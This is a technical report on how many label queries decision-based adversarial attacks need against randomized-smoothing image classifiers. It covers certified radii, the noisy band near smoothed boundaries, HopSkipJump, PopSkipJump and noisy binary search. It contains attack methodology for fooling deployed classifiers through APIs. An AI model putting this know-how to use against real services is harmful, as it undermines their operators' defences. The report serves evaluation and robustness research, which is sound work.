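# How many queries label-only attacks need against randomized-smoothing classifiers

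## What a smoothed classifier returns and what the attacker sees

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier, usually an image classifier, more resistant to small malicious changes in its input. The operator adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs each copy through an ordinary classifier and returns the most common label. An attacker who can send images and see only the returned labels can still search for a slightly altered image that gets a wrong label. The number of images the attacker must send is a common measure of how practical the attack is. This number is harder to establish for a smoothed classifier than for an ordinary one, because fresh noise can change the label returned for the same image from one query to the next.

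The attacker is looking for an *adversarial perturbation*, a vector δ of pixel changes so small that the original image x and x + δ look the same to a person, but the classifier labels x correctly and x + δ wrongly. The size of δ is its ℓ2 norm ‖δ‖, or Euclidean length, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1.

### Votes and returned labels

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the method its standard form. It starts from a *base classifier* f, an ordinary deterministic model that maps an image to a class. Smoothing wraps f in a second classifier g:

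g(x) = argmax over classes c of P( f(x + ε) = c ), with ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

Here ε is a vector of Gaussian noise with one independent draw per pixel value, each with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The formula picks the class that f is most likely to return when the noise is drawn at random. The operator fixes σ once for all inputs, and a larger σ increases robustness but lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers got 67% of clean images right at σ = 0.25 and 44% at σ = 1.0, even though the base classifier had been trained on noisy images.

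This g is the *ideal smoothed classifier*. It is deterministic, but nobody can run it because the exact probabilities can't be computed when f is a neural network. An operator instead approximates it by drawing n noise vectors, collecting the label that f gives to each noisy copy (one *vote* per copy) and taking the majority. An attacker queries this approximation, the *sampled smoothed classifier*. In *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) write the ideal classifier as g_σ and the sampled one as g_σ,n.

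Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure, PREDICT, abstains when the vote is too close. It takes the two highest class counts among the n votes, n_A and n_B, and applies a two-sided binomial test to the hypothesis that each of these n_A + n_B votes was equally likely to go to either class. If the p-value is at most a chosen α, PREDICT returns the leading class, and otherwise it abstains. The probability that it returns a class other than g(x) is at most α. With n = 100 and α = 0.001, the leading class needs at least 67 votes against 33 (author's calculation, assuming that all votes fall on two classes).

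The abstention test does little harm on ordinary images. At σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, PREDICT abstained on 12% of ImageNet test images with 100 votes, on 4% with 1,000 and on 1% with 10,000. Most of the abstentions at 100 votes were on images that g got wrong anyway, so accuracy was 65%, compared with 69% at 10,000 votes. But Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can make PREDICT abstain at a high rate with a perturbation that leaves just over half of the probability on the right class and just under half on another. An abstention also reveals to the attacker that the vote was close. Maho and colleagues leave out the test, so their sampled classifier returns the majority class for every query.

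### The certified radius

The appeal of smoothing is that it comes with a proof. If a single vote at x goes to the leading class with probability p, and p is above one half, then g returns that same class for every x + δ with ‖δ‖ smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

R is the *certified radius* and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so its inverse Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 ≈ 0.32. A perturbation of that length could change one pixel value by about 82 levels on the 0–255 scale, or a thousand pixel values by two or three levels each.

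The proof considers the worst base classifier for a given p, which is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. Moving from x to x + δ lowers that classifier's probability of the leading class from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other base classifier with the same p keeps the probability at least as high. The bound is also tight, because for any perturbation longer than R, some base classifier with the same p changes its smoothed label.

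The formula treats all classes except the leading one as a single class. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) compares it with Cohen and colleagues' two-class version, R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the leading class and the runner-up. The two-class version never gives a smaller radius and can certify one even when p₁ is below one half, but it requires simultaneous confidence bounds on several related quantities.

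The exact value of p is also unknown. Cohen and colleagues' certification procedure estimates the leading class from 100 votes, then draws another 100,000 votes, computes a lower confidence bound on p and puts that bound into the formula. It needs so many because the number of votes limits the radius it can certify. Even if all n votes agree, the bound on p is only α^(1/n). For α = 0.001 and σ = 0.25, 100 unanimous votes certify a radius of about 0.375 (author's calculation from that formula). Certifying a radius of 4σ takes roughly 100,000 votes.

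### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies to the ideal smoothed classifier. Maho and colleagues stress that this classifier does not exist in practice, and that the sampled one behaves like it only as the number of noise samples n goes to infinity. The difference matters inside the certified radius as well as outside it.

If the base classifier in the example above (σ = 0.25, p = 0.9, R ≈ 0.32) is the worst case from the proof, a perturbation of length 0.30 in the worst direction lowers the probability of a correct vote to Φ(1.28 − 1.20) ≈ 0.53. The ideal label stays correct because the perturbation lies within the radius. With 100 votes, however, a plain majority returns the wrong class about one time in four, and PREDICT with α = 0.001 abstains more than 99% of the time (author's calculations, for two classes, independent votes and ties broken at random). Both outcomes are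 consistent with the theorem, which does not cover labels computed from a sample of 100 votes.

The *smoothed boundary* is the set of points where the ideal classifier is tied between the original class and another. With two classes, the sampled classifier is equally likely to return either label there, at any n. A *noisy band* surrounds the boundary, where returned labels often change between repeats of the same query. Its width depends on σ and n. All of this assumes *independent noise*, meaning that the operator draws fresh noise for every query.

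### The label-only setting

In a *label-only attack* (also called "decision-based" or "hard-label"), the attacker sends an input and receives the top label. *GuidedRay* (2026) assumes that the attacker has no access to the architecture, parameters, gradients, class scores or training data, and must stay within a fixed query budget and a limit on perturbation size. Its attack is *targeted*, meaning that the attacker wants one particular wrong class. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) considers an *untargeted* attack, in which any wrong class will do, and assumes that the attacker reaches the model through something like an online API. In *GuidedRay*'s threat model, a defence does not change the attacker's access, so a smoothed classifier offers the same interface as an undefended one.

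Labels carry much less information than scores. An attacker who can read scores sees whether a small step has made the correct class less likely. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) explains that a small change in the input can flip the label only near the decision boundary, and that everywhere else a query returns the same label as the previous one. Label-only attacks therefore have to find the boundary first and then work there.

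### HopSkipJump on a deterministic classifier

Most of the work on smoothed classifiers starts from the attack in *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019), which assumes a deterministic classifier. The attacker begins with a point that the classifier labels wrongly, at any distance from x. For an untargeted attack, this can be x blended with increasing amounts of random noise until the label changes. For a targeted attack, it is an image of the target class. Each round has three steps.

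1. **Bisect to the boundary.** Query the midpoint between the misclassified point and x. If the midpoint is misclassified too, it becomes the new far end of the interval, and if not, the new near end. Repeat until the interval is shorter than a fraction d^(−3/2) of the original segment, where d is the number of input values, and keep the misclassified end. For an ImageNet image, with d = 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528, this takes 26 queries (author's calculation).
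2. **Estimate the boundary normal**, the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Draw B random unit vectors u and query the current point plus δu for each, where δ now stands for a small *probe radius*. Average the vectors, counting u with a plus sign if its probe is misclassified and with a minus sign if it is not. The parts that run along the boundary cancel on average, and what remains points towards the misclassified side. B is 100 in the first round and grows with the square root of the round number.
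3. **Step and repeat.** Move from the boundary point along the estimated normal. In round t the first step to try is the current distance to x divided by √t. Halve it until the new point is misclassified, then go back to the bisection with that point.

The step moves away from the boundary, and the next bisection returns to it along a different line, usually at a point closer to x. Chen and colleagues prove that if the attack uses the true normal and suitable step sizes, the line from x to the boundary point turns until it is perpendicular to the boundary, as it is at a locally nearest point. Most of the queries are probes. Ten rounds on an ImageNet image take about 2,250 probes and 260 bisection queries, plus a few for the step sizes (author's calculation from the default settings).

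Of the three steps, bisection depends most on exact answers, because one wrong answer discards the half of the interval that contains the crossing, and nothing later in the search recovers it. *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021), which rebuilds the attack for classifiers with random answers, gives this as a main reason why small amounts of noise break the original. The search can end far from the boundary or on the wrong side of it. The step-size test has the same weakness on a smaller scale. A false "misclassified" gives the next bisection two endpoints on the same side of the boundary, and a false "correct" halves the step unnecessarily. *PopSkipJump* drops this test because checking whether a point is really misclassified takes many queries when answers are random.

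The normal estimate tolerates errors better because it averages over many probes. A few wrong signs only dilute it, and more probes make up the loss. But the estimate is valid only near the boundary, so any error in the bisection carries over to it. Maho and colleagues report that HopSkipJump sometimes crashed against a smoothed classifier because every probe returned the same label, leaving nothing to average. They also tested two other label-only attacks, SurFree and RayS, and found that bisection is the only tool all three share.

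### Label queries and votes

The attacker's effort is measured in *label queries*, each consisting of one input sent and one label returned. To answer each query, the defender runs the full base classifier n times, and each run produces one vote.

The obstacles to sending many queries depend on the service. Chen and colleagues mention rate limits, fees per query, and filters that treat a burst of near-identical images as fraud. When they wrote, Google's vision API allowed 1,800 requests a minute, enough for 10,000 queries in less than six minutes, so fees or filters might hinder an attacker more than a rate limit of that kind.

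The defender's computing time per query grows with n. On Cohen and colleagues' hardware, PREDICT took 0.15 seconds per image at n = 100 and 15 seconds at n = 10,000. Answering 10,000 label queries would therefore have taken that hardware 25 minutes at n = 100 and about 42 hours at n = 10,000 (author's calculation), although the attacker's query count is the same in both cases. Maho and colleagues found values of n from 100 to 100,000 in the smoothing literature.

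A reported number of "queries" or "model calls" therefore means little unless the reader also knows n. In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments with Gaussian noise, for instance, the classifier adds noise once and returns the result, so n is 1 and each label query uses one vote. Their counts do not carry over directly to a system that takes a majority of 100 votes.

Sampling votes takes so much compute that some designs avoid it. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images at 100,000 votes each takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours. They train a second network to predict the distribution of votes in a single pass, and calibrate it so that its radii are conservative with high probability. Its certified accuracy was within 0.84 percentage points of that from the usual sampling. Such a system draws no noise when it answers a query. If the network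 is deterministic, as image classifiers normally are at inference, repeated queries return the same label and the original HopSkipJump applies without changes. Anyone measuring query counts therefore needs to know first whether the system samples votes or predicts them.

### Why count queries when there is a certificate

Within its radius R, the certificate guarantees that the ideal classifier's prediction will not change, even if the attacker has unlimited queries and full knowledge of the model. No attack experiment can establish this. But the certificate rules out only small adversarial perturbations. It does not show how far beyond R the first misclassified point lies, or how many queries an attacker would need to find it.

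The distance to the nearest label change can be barely larger than R or exceed it by any factor. Cohen and colleagues show that for a linear base classifier with two classes, a label-changing perturbation exists just outside R. They also construct a base classifier for which R is arbitrarily close to zero although g never changes its label anywhere. Real networks fall somewhere in between. Delattre and colleagues describe a persistent gap between certified robustness and the robustness measured by attacks, and in Maho and colleagues' 2022 experiments the attacks ended with perturbations at least 30 times as long as the certified radii. Many images also have no useful certificate. At σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier labeled 67% of images correctly and could certify 49% at a radius of 0.5, so it labeled 18% correctly with no guarantee at that distance.

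For those images, and for all perturbations longer than R, an evaluator has to run attacks and record what they find and how many label queries they use. This count is an upper bound on the number of queries an attacker needs, since a better attack may need fewer. A misclassified point may still exist when an attack fails within its query budget. If a single wrong label can make the attack fail, the failure may reflect noise in the labels more than the distance to the boundary.

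## How noisy one answer is near the boundary

The probability that a single vote goes to the original class and the number of votes together determine how reliable a returned label is. Both lead to simple formulas when the boundary is flat, which is also the sharpest case possible with two classes.

### From one vote to a majority

Suppose that a flat boundary separates the original class from a single other class. Let t be the distance from the query point to the boundary, positive on the original class's side and negative on the other side. Only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can carry a noisy copy across it. That component is a normal variable with standard deviation σ, whatever the number of pixels, so

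P(one vote for the original class) = Φ(t/σ)

Cohen and colleagues derive this formula for linear base classifiers and show that smoothing does not move such a classifier's boundary. With σ = 0.25, a vote at t = 0.01 goes to the original class 51.6% of the time. The probability reaches 84% only at t = 0.25.

A majority of n votes is more reliable. Close to the boundary, Φ(t/σ) is approximately 1/2 + t/(σ√(2π)). The share of votes for the original class has this value as its mean, and its standard deviation is about 1/(2√n). The returned label is the original class when the share is above one half. Dividing the mean's excess over one half by the standard deviation gives

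P(returned label is the original class) ≈ Φ(t/w), with w = σ√(π/2)/√n

This is the author's calculation, which assumes two classes, independent votes and ties broken at random. The length w is the half-width of the noisy band. At a distance w from the boundary, the returned label agrees with the ideal classifier 84% of the time, and at 2w it agrees 98% of the time. The approximation needs a large n. For n = 1, the single-vote formula is exact and w is σ.

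For σ = 0.25, the probability that the label agrees with the ideal classifier is as follows (author's calculation):

| Distance from boundary | n = 1 (w = 0.25) | n = 100 (w ≈ 0.031) | n = 1,000 (w ≈ 0.010) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 52% | 62% | 84% |
| 0.02 | 53% | 74% | 98% |
| 0.05 | 58% | 94% | above 99.9% |
| 0.10 | 66% | 99.9% | above 99.9% |
| 0.20 | 79% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |

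Since w shrinks with the square root of n, the defender has to run four times as many votes to halve the band.

The width w matters mainly relative to the distance from the original image to the boundary. In the earlier example, with σ = 0.25 and 90% of votes correct, a flat boundary lies 0.32 from the image. With 100 votes per label, the band begins about ten widths from the image, and labels near the image are almost always right. With one vote per label, 10% of labels are wrong even for the unmodified image, so the attacker gets noisy labels along the whole path.

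### Why no base classifier gives a sharper boundary

With two classes, a real network, whose boundary is not flat, cannot switch from one label to the other more abruptly than a network with a flat boundary. This follows from a result behind the certified radius. Salman, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, prove that Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the probability of a vote for a given class, changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. This means that Φ⁻¹(p) is *Lipschitz* with constant 1/σ.

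The proof that Φ⁻¹(p) changes at a rate of at most 1/σ starts with σ = 1 and bounds how fast p can change as the input moves in a direction u. This rate is the average, over all noise vectors X, of X·u for vectors that produce a vote for the class and zero for the rest. For a fixed p, the average is largest when the votes come from exactly the noise vectors with the largest values of X·u. The base classifier then has a flat boundary perpendicular to u, and the rate is φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the standard normal density. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so Φ⁻¹(p) changes at a rate of at most 1. Rescaling the noise gives 1/σ.

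Certification applies this limit starting from the image, where it implies that Φ⁻¹(p) cannot fall to zero within a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p), the certified radius. The limit also applies starting from a two-class tie, where Φ⁻¹(p) is zero. At distance t from the nearest tie, Φ⁻¹(p) is therefore at most t/σ, and p is at most Φ(t/σ). A higher p makes a majority vote more reliable, so the percentages in the table are the highest that any base classifier can reach with two classes. The defender can narrow the band below w only by lowering σ or raising n.

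The limit is slightly looser with more than two classes. If other classes take some of the votes at the tie, fewer votes go to the two leaders, and the difference between their counts varies less. The band can be up to about 11% narrower than w, when each leader holds about 27% of the votes and several weaker classes share the rest (author's calculation, for large n, from the same limit applied to both leaders).

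A smoother base model can make the band wider. Delattre and colleagues derive a smaller maximum rate of change for a system that averages the model's class probabilities instead of counting votes, if those probabilities change by at most L per unit of distance. Their example uses L = 4 and σ = 0.12, based on a network designed to have a small L. At a tie, the maximum rate for Φ⁻¹(p) is then about 7.0 instead of 8.3 (calculated for this report from their theorem). For a standard ResNet-110 trained with noise of σ = 0.25, they estimate an L of about 25, and with smoothing noise of the same size the maximum falls by only about 0.1%. The theorem does not lower the maximum for systems that count votes, because a vote jumps from one class to another however smoothly the underlying probabilities change.

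### Crossing at an angle

An attacker usually moves along a line that does not meet the boundary at a right angle. If the line makes an angle θ with the boundary normal, a step of length r along it changes the distance to the boundary by r cos θ, so the band's half-width along the line is w/cos θ. At 60 degrees, this is twice w, or about 0.063 for σ = 0.25 and n = 100.

The distance from the image to the crossing grows by the same factor, so for a flat boundary, the noisy part of the path is the same fraction of that distance at every angle. With the image 0.32 from the boundary and 100 votes, w is about 10% of the distance to the crossing. A shallow approach gives a longer perturbation, and its crossing point is uncertain by a larger absolute amount.

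### Curved boundaries move

Smoothing can shift a curved boundary as well as blur it. If the original class's region bulges outward, noise in almost any direction tends to carry points just inside the base boundary out of the region. Most of their votes then go to the other class, so the smoothed boundary lies closer to the image than the base boundary does. If the other class's region bulges towards the image, smoothing moves the boundary farther from the image.

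Maho and colleagues describe this with an approximation from reliability engineering. For a point at distance βσ inside the base boundary, the probability of a wrong vote is about

Φ(−β) × ∏ 1/√(1 + βκᵢ)

where the κᵢ are the boundary's curvatures in its d − 1 perpendicular directions. Negative curvatures, which correspond to an outward bulge, raise the probability of a wrong vote. The formula indicates the direction of the shift better than its size. At β = 0 it gives one half whatever the curvatures are, although a point on a curved base boundary is generally not a tie.

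A ball-shaped region shows how slight curvature in many directions can move the boundary by far more than w, although no real class region is a ball. In d dimensions, the noise adds σ²d on average to a point's squared distance from the centre, so the smoothed boundary of a ball of radius r has a radius of about √(r² − σ²d). For an ImageNet input with 150,528 values and σ = 0.25, a ball of radius 200 shrinks to about 175, and a ball of radius below about 97 disappears. The noisy band around the ball of radius 200 is only about 7% wider than in the flat case (author's calculations, treating the squared distance as normally distributed).

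Trained networks show some evidence of such shifts. Maho and colleagues attacked an undefended ResNet-50 with full access to its gradients and found a point on its boundary. They had to move about 4.0 further from the original image in the same direction to reach the smoothed boundary. By comparison, w for a flat boundary is about 0.019 with 100 votes and σ = 0.15, the larger of the two noise levels in their attacks on smoothed versions of this network. Their result is for a single image, so it does not establish a typical shift, but it shows that an adversarial example for the base classifier can be a poor starting point for measuring the band.

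In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020), Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues prove that bounded class regions shrink when σ is large enough. They also report accuracy by class on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Their smoothed classifier correctly labeled 67% of cats and 92% of automobiles at σ = 0.12, and 22% of cats and 68% of ships at σ = 1.00. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) summarizes their explanation that cats lie mostly in bounded, convex regions, which shrink, and ships mostly in regions of the opposite shape, which grow. Accuracy is only indirect evidence of where a boundary lies, especially because the base classifiers were also trained with noise of the same size. But the imbalance between classes persisted when Mohapatra and colleagues smoothed models trained without noise. An evaluator should therefore expect the shift to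 vary by class and locate the smoothed boundary separately for each image.

### Abstentions mark the boundary region

The figures so far assume that the defender always returns the majority class. Under PREDICT with 100 votes and an error level of 0.001, the leading class rarely gets the 67 votes it needs near the boundary. For σ = 0.25 and a flat boundary, the outcomes on the original class's side are (author's calculation):

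| Distance from boundary | Original class returned | Abstention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04% | 99.9% |
| 0.02 | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| 0.05 | 4% | 96% |
| 0.10 | 42% | 58% |
| 0.15 | 91% | 9% |
| 0.20 | 99.8% | 0.2% |

PREDICT abstains more than half the time within about 0.106 of the boundary on either side, a region about 0.21 wide. For large n, the half-width is about 3.3w at this error level, or 0.033 for 1,000 votes and 0.010 for 10,000.

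Abstentions protect users from unreliable labels, but they also give the attacker a third answer. At t = 0.05, PREDICT almost always abstains, so the attacker learns that the query is in a known narrow region, whereas a single label from a plain majority looks the same there as it does far from the boundary. As the attacker moves along a line perpendicular to the boundary, the answers change from the original class to abstentions about 0.106 before the boundary, and from abstentions to the other class about 0.106 after it. The midpoint between the two changes estimates the position of the smoothed boundary. Each change is about as gradual as the switch between labels under a plain majority.

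The measured distance depends on whether the evaluator counts abstentions as misclassifications. For the image 0.32 from the boundary, PREDICT abstains half the time once the perturbation reaches about 0.21, well inside the certified radius. It does not return the wrong class half the time until the perturbation reaches about 0.43. Counting abstentions as misclassifications would roughly halve the reported perturbation for the same attack.

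### Estimating the width from repeated labels

An evaluator can calculate w from σ and n, but the result is a best case that ignores the angle and the local shape of the boundary. To measure the width directly, the evaluator can repeat queries at a few points on one line:

1. Choose a line from the original image to a misclassified point, and find a stretch where repeated queries return both labels.
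2. Pick three to five points sₖ across this stretch, measured as distances from the original image. Send each point m times and record the fraction qₖ of answers that are the original class.
3. Plot Φ⁻¹(qₖ) against sₖ. Under the flat model, the points fall on a straight line with slope −1/w, which crosses zero at the boundary.

The w in this fit is the half-width along the chosen line, which includes the effect of the angle. Points with fractions between about 10% and 90% are the most useful. If all m answers agree, Φ⁻¹ is infinite and the point cannot go on the plot. Fitting Φ((s₀ − s)/w) to the raw counts by maximum likelihood, where s₀ is the position of the boundary, avoids this problem.

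For example, suppose the classifier returns the original class in 84 of 100 answers at one point and in 16 of 100 at a point 0.06 further along. Φ⁻¹ is 0.99 at the first point and −0.99 at the second, so the estimate of w is 0.06/1.99 ≈ 0.030, and the boundary lies halfway between the points. These 200 queries give w with a standard error of about 11%, and the boundary position with a standard error of about 0.11w (author's calculation, for independent labels). A straight line fits any two points, so the evaluator needs at least a third to test the straight-line model. A bend in the plot indicates that the boundary's shape changes within the band or that a third class is receiving votes.

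The attack by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues fits a similar curve while it searches. It models the probability of the original class along the line as ε + (1 − 2ε)S(s(x − z)), where S(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−4y)), z is the centre of the crossing, s is its steepness and ε is a constant rate of wrong answers that persists far from the boundary. With ε = 0 and x in units of distance, w ≈ 0.4/s gives both curves the same slope at the centre, and they differ by at most two percentage points (author's calculation). Smoothing noise alone does not produce this constant error rate, because votes become nearly unanimous far from a flat boundary. A clearly positive ε therefore suggests another source of wrong labels, or a class region too irregular for the flat model.

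The limit on sharpness gives a way to check the measurement: with two classes, the measured w should be at least σ√(π/2)/√n, apart from sampling error. If w is much larger, the line probably crosses the boundary at a shallow angle or the boundary is not locally flat. If w is much smaller, the system is probably using more votes or less noise than its operator stated, or is reusing noise between queries. If σ is known but n is not, and the noise is independent, the same relation gives a lower bound on the number of votes, n ≥ (π/2)(σ/w)². With σ = 0.25 and a measured w of 0.030, the bound is about 109 votes, which is compatible with a true value of 100 given the 11% standard error in w.

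## Finding the boundary along a line when answers are noisy

An attacker has to find the noisy band before working inside it. Bisection needs very few queries to do this but cannot recover from a wrong answer, as a short run shows.

### One wrong answer in a bisection

Suppose the line is divided into 16 equal intervals, with the original image at position 0 and a misclassified point at position 16. The boundary crosses the line at 5.5. The table shows two runs of bisection, one with correct answers and one with an error in the second answer.

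| Step | Correct answers | Interval kept | One error | Interval kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8: misclassified | 0–8 | 8: misclassified | 0–8 |
| 2 | 4: original class | 4–8 | 4: misclassified (error) | 0–4 |
| 3 | 6: misclassified | 4–6 | 2: original class | 2–4 |
| 4 | 5: original class | 5–6 | 3: original class | 3–4 |

In the second run, the last two answers are correct, but they can only move the search back towards position 4, where the error happened. The search returns 4 as a misclassified point, although 4 is on the original class's side, 1.5 intervals short of the boundary at 5.5. Further steps would bring the result closer to 4, not to the boundary.

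Even if each answer has only a 5% chance of being wrong, the 26-step bisection that HopSkipJump uses on an ImageNet image has a 74% chance of containing at least one error, assuming independent errors (author's calculation). In 2021, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the complete attack on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and replaced a share of the returned labels at random. HopSkipJump's median perturbation was about 3.5 times as long with 5% of labels replaced as with none, and six times as long with 10%. Errors in the later stages of the attack also contributed to these increases.

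A smoothed classifier makes most of its errors inside the noisy band, which limits how far from the boundary bisection usually ends. With σ = 0.25 and n = 100, bisection tends to end within a few hundredths of a flat boundary. With n = 1, the band is so wide that the final error can be nearly 0.32, the distance from the image to the boundary in the earlier example.

### Repeating each query

The simplest remedy is to keep bisecting but send each query r times and follow the majority of the r labels. The attacker is then taking a majority vote over labels that may each already be the majority of n votes.

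Consider a line with 1,024 possible positions for the crossing, where every answer is right 60% of the time regardless of position. Bisection takes ten steps. To keep the total probability of failure below 5%, the attacker can allow each step a failure probability of 0.5%. The number of repeats then depends on how the attacker bounds the error of a majority (author's calculations):

- **Normal approximation.** The share of correct labels has mean 0.6 and standard deviation √(0.24/r). The mean must lie 2.58 standard deviations above one half, which gives r ≈ 160 and about 1,600 labels in total.
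- **Hoeffding's inequality**, which holds for every r without approximation. The majority is wrong with probability at most exp(−2r × 0.1²). Setting this to 0.005 gives r ≈ 265 and about 2,650 labels in total.

Repeating each query only a few times helps less than one might expect. In the MNIST test, HopSkipJump with three repeats per query still produced perturbations 2.2 times as long when 10% of labels were random.

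Repetition also uses the most labels where they help least. Far from a smoothed boundary, one label is enough, while very close to it even thousands may not reveal the majority label. At σ = 0.25 and n = 100, a point 0.001 from the boundary would need about 10,000 repeats to reduce the error to 0.5% (author's calculation). The attacker gains little from those repeats, since a point that close is a good enough estimate of the boundary whichever side it is on.

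### Noisy binary search

A noisy binary search keeps a probability for each interval of the line and updates all of them after every answer, without discarding any interval. Burnashev and Zigangirov (1974), in *An Interval Estimation Problem for Controlled Observations*, studied the basic case, in which the chance of each result depends only on whether the unknown position is to the left or right of the measured point. In the version with two possible answers, each answer is right with the same probability ½ + ε, independently of the others, where ε is the margin over guessing. If answers are right 60% of the time, ε = 0.1.

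The search starts with equal probabilities and queries the position that splits the total probability in half. It then multiplies the probabilities on the side the answer indicates by 1 + 2ε and those on the other side by 1 − 2ε. With ε = 0.1, the factors are 1.2 and 0.8, so two opposite answers at the same position almost cancel. Plain bisection is the case ε = ½, where the factors are 2 and 0, so a probability that becomes zero stays zero whatever the later answers are.

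On the 16-interval line, suppose the attacker expects answers to be right 95% of the time and the second answer is again wrong. The search queries positions 8, 4, 2 and 3, as bisection did. By then most of the probability is in the interval 3–4, and the search queries position 4 again. The answer is now correct and offsets the earlier wrong one. The search then queries 6 and 5, and after seven answers the correct interval, 5–6, has a probability of 81% (author's calculation, rounding each query to the nearest whole position).

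The minimum number of labels follows from how much information each one can carry. An answer that is right with probability ½ + ε carries at most

C = 1 − H(½ + ε) bits, with H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where H is the entropy of a yes/no outcome with probability p, measured in bits. C is the *capacity* of the answer, and for small ε it is about 2.9ε². At ε = 0.1, C is 0.029. Picking one of N = 1,024 positions takes log₂ N = 10 bits, so the search needs about 10/0.029 ≈ 345 labels to leading order.

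Reaching a stated reliability takes more. For a failure probability η, the average number of labels in Burnashev and Zigangirov's method is at most

(1/C) × [ log₂ N + log₂(1/η) + log₂((1 + 2ε)/(1 − 2ε)) ]

according to Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*. For the example with η = 0.05, this comes to about 513 labels (author's calculation), roughly a third of what majority voting takes under the normal approximation. Gretta and Price also prove a lower bound on the average for any method, which here is about 290 labels. It is below 345 because a method that may fail 5% of the time can save some labels.

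### When reliability changes along the line

A smoothed classifier's answers become less reliable as the search nears the boundary, so the fixed-noise model does not fit it. *Noisy binary search and its applications* (Karp and Kleinberg, 2007) introduced a model that allows for this. In it, the probability of heads increases from one coin to the next along a row, and the task is to find where that probability passes a target τ. For the attacker, each position on the line is a coin, "heads" is a misclassified label, and τ is one half.

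Neighbouring coins may be almost identical, so the model allows any answer whose probability is within a tolerance ε of τ, where the searcher chooses ε. For a flat smoothed boundary, ε = 0.1 allows points within about 0.25w of the crossing, where w is the half-width of the noisy band. At σ = 0.25, this distance is 0.063 for n = 1 and 0.008 for n = 100 (author's calculation).

Karp and Kleinberg showed that finding the boundary takes on the order of (log N)/ε² samples for a fixed failure probability, and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Bisection with repetition needs an extra factor of order log log N, because each step has to be more reliable when there are more steps. But this factor grows so slowly that constant factors matter more. Gretta and Price estimate that the better of Karp and Kleinberg's two algorithms beats bisection with repetition only when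 N exceeds about 10 to the power of 10¹¹.

Gretta and Price reduced the constant to the best possible value. With probability at least 1 − η, their algorithm finds an acceptable position within

(1/C) × [ log₂ N + O( (log N)^(2/3) (log 1/η)^(1/3) + log(1/η) ) ]

queries. C is the same capacity as before when τ is one half, and O(·) stands for terms up to an unspecified constant factor. The failure probability now adds to the cost, whereas in Karp and Kleinberg's bound it multiplies it.

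The algorithm uses most of its queries for the same updates as the fixed-noise search. These updates can keep moving among several nearly tied positions without putting most of the probability on any one of them. Gretta and Price prove that in this case a known fraction of the queried positions are acceptable. Their algorithm therefore takes evenly spaced entries from the sorted list of queried positions, runs a second, much smaller search over them, and tests the resulting candidates directly.

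For a line with about a thousand positions, the practical gain is small. In Gretta and Price's 2023 simulations at ε = 0.1, their method beat repetition only above about 1,000 positions, and it used 2.3 times fewer samples at a billion positions. The terms inside O(·) limit the gain. With N = 1,024 and η = 0.05, the first of these terms is about 7.6, compared with 10 for log₂ N, using base-2 logarithms and leaving out the unknown constant (author's calculation).

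These guarantees are also based on the worst case, in which every answer is only 60% reliable. Gretta and Price leave open the problem of finding a method that uses fewer queries when most answers are more reliable than that. With smoothed classifiers, most answers usually are more reliable, since labels outside the band are almost always right. An attacker can exploit this by assuming a shape for the band.

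### PopSkipJump's search

PopSkipJump, the attack by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, searches by fitting the S-shaped curve from the previous section, called a *sigmoid*. It learns the curve's centre, slope and error floor (the constant rate of wrong answers) together:

1. **Set up a grid.** The attack lists possible combinations of centre, slope and error floor, and gives them equal probability. For CIFAR-10 images, the grid has 301 centres, 31 slopes and two error floors.
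2. **Choose a query.** For each candidate position on the line, the attack computes the *mutual information* between the answer and the three unknowns. This is the number of bits by which the answer is expected to reduce the uncertainty about them. The attack queries the position with the highest value.
3. **Update.** Bayes' rule raises the probability of combinations that predicted the answer and lowers the others.
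4. **Check whether to stop.** After every ten or so queries, the attack computes how many probes the next stage, the estimate of the boundary normal, would need at the current level of uncertainty. It stops if this number has changed by no more than the number of search queries since the last check.
5. **Return the centre**, averaged over the remaining uncertainty.

Choosing each query by mutual information lets the same rule guide both parts of the search. At first, the most informative query is near the middle of the plausible range, as in bisection. Once the centre is roughly known, queries near it help refine its position, and queries on the slopes of the curve show how wide the band is. For a deterministic classifier, the procedure reduces to ordinary bisection.

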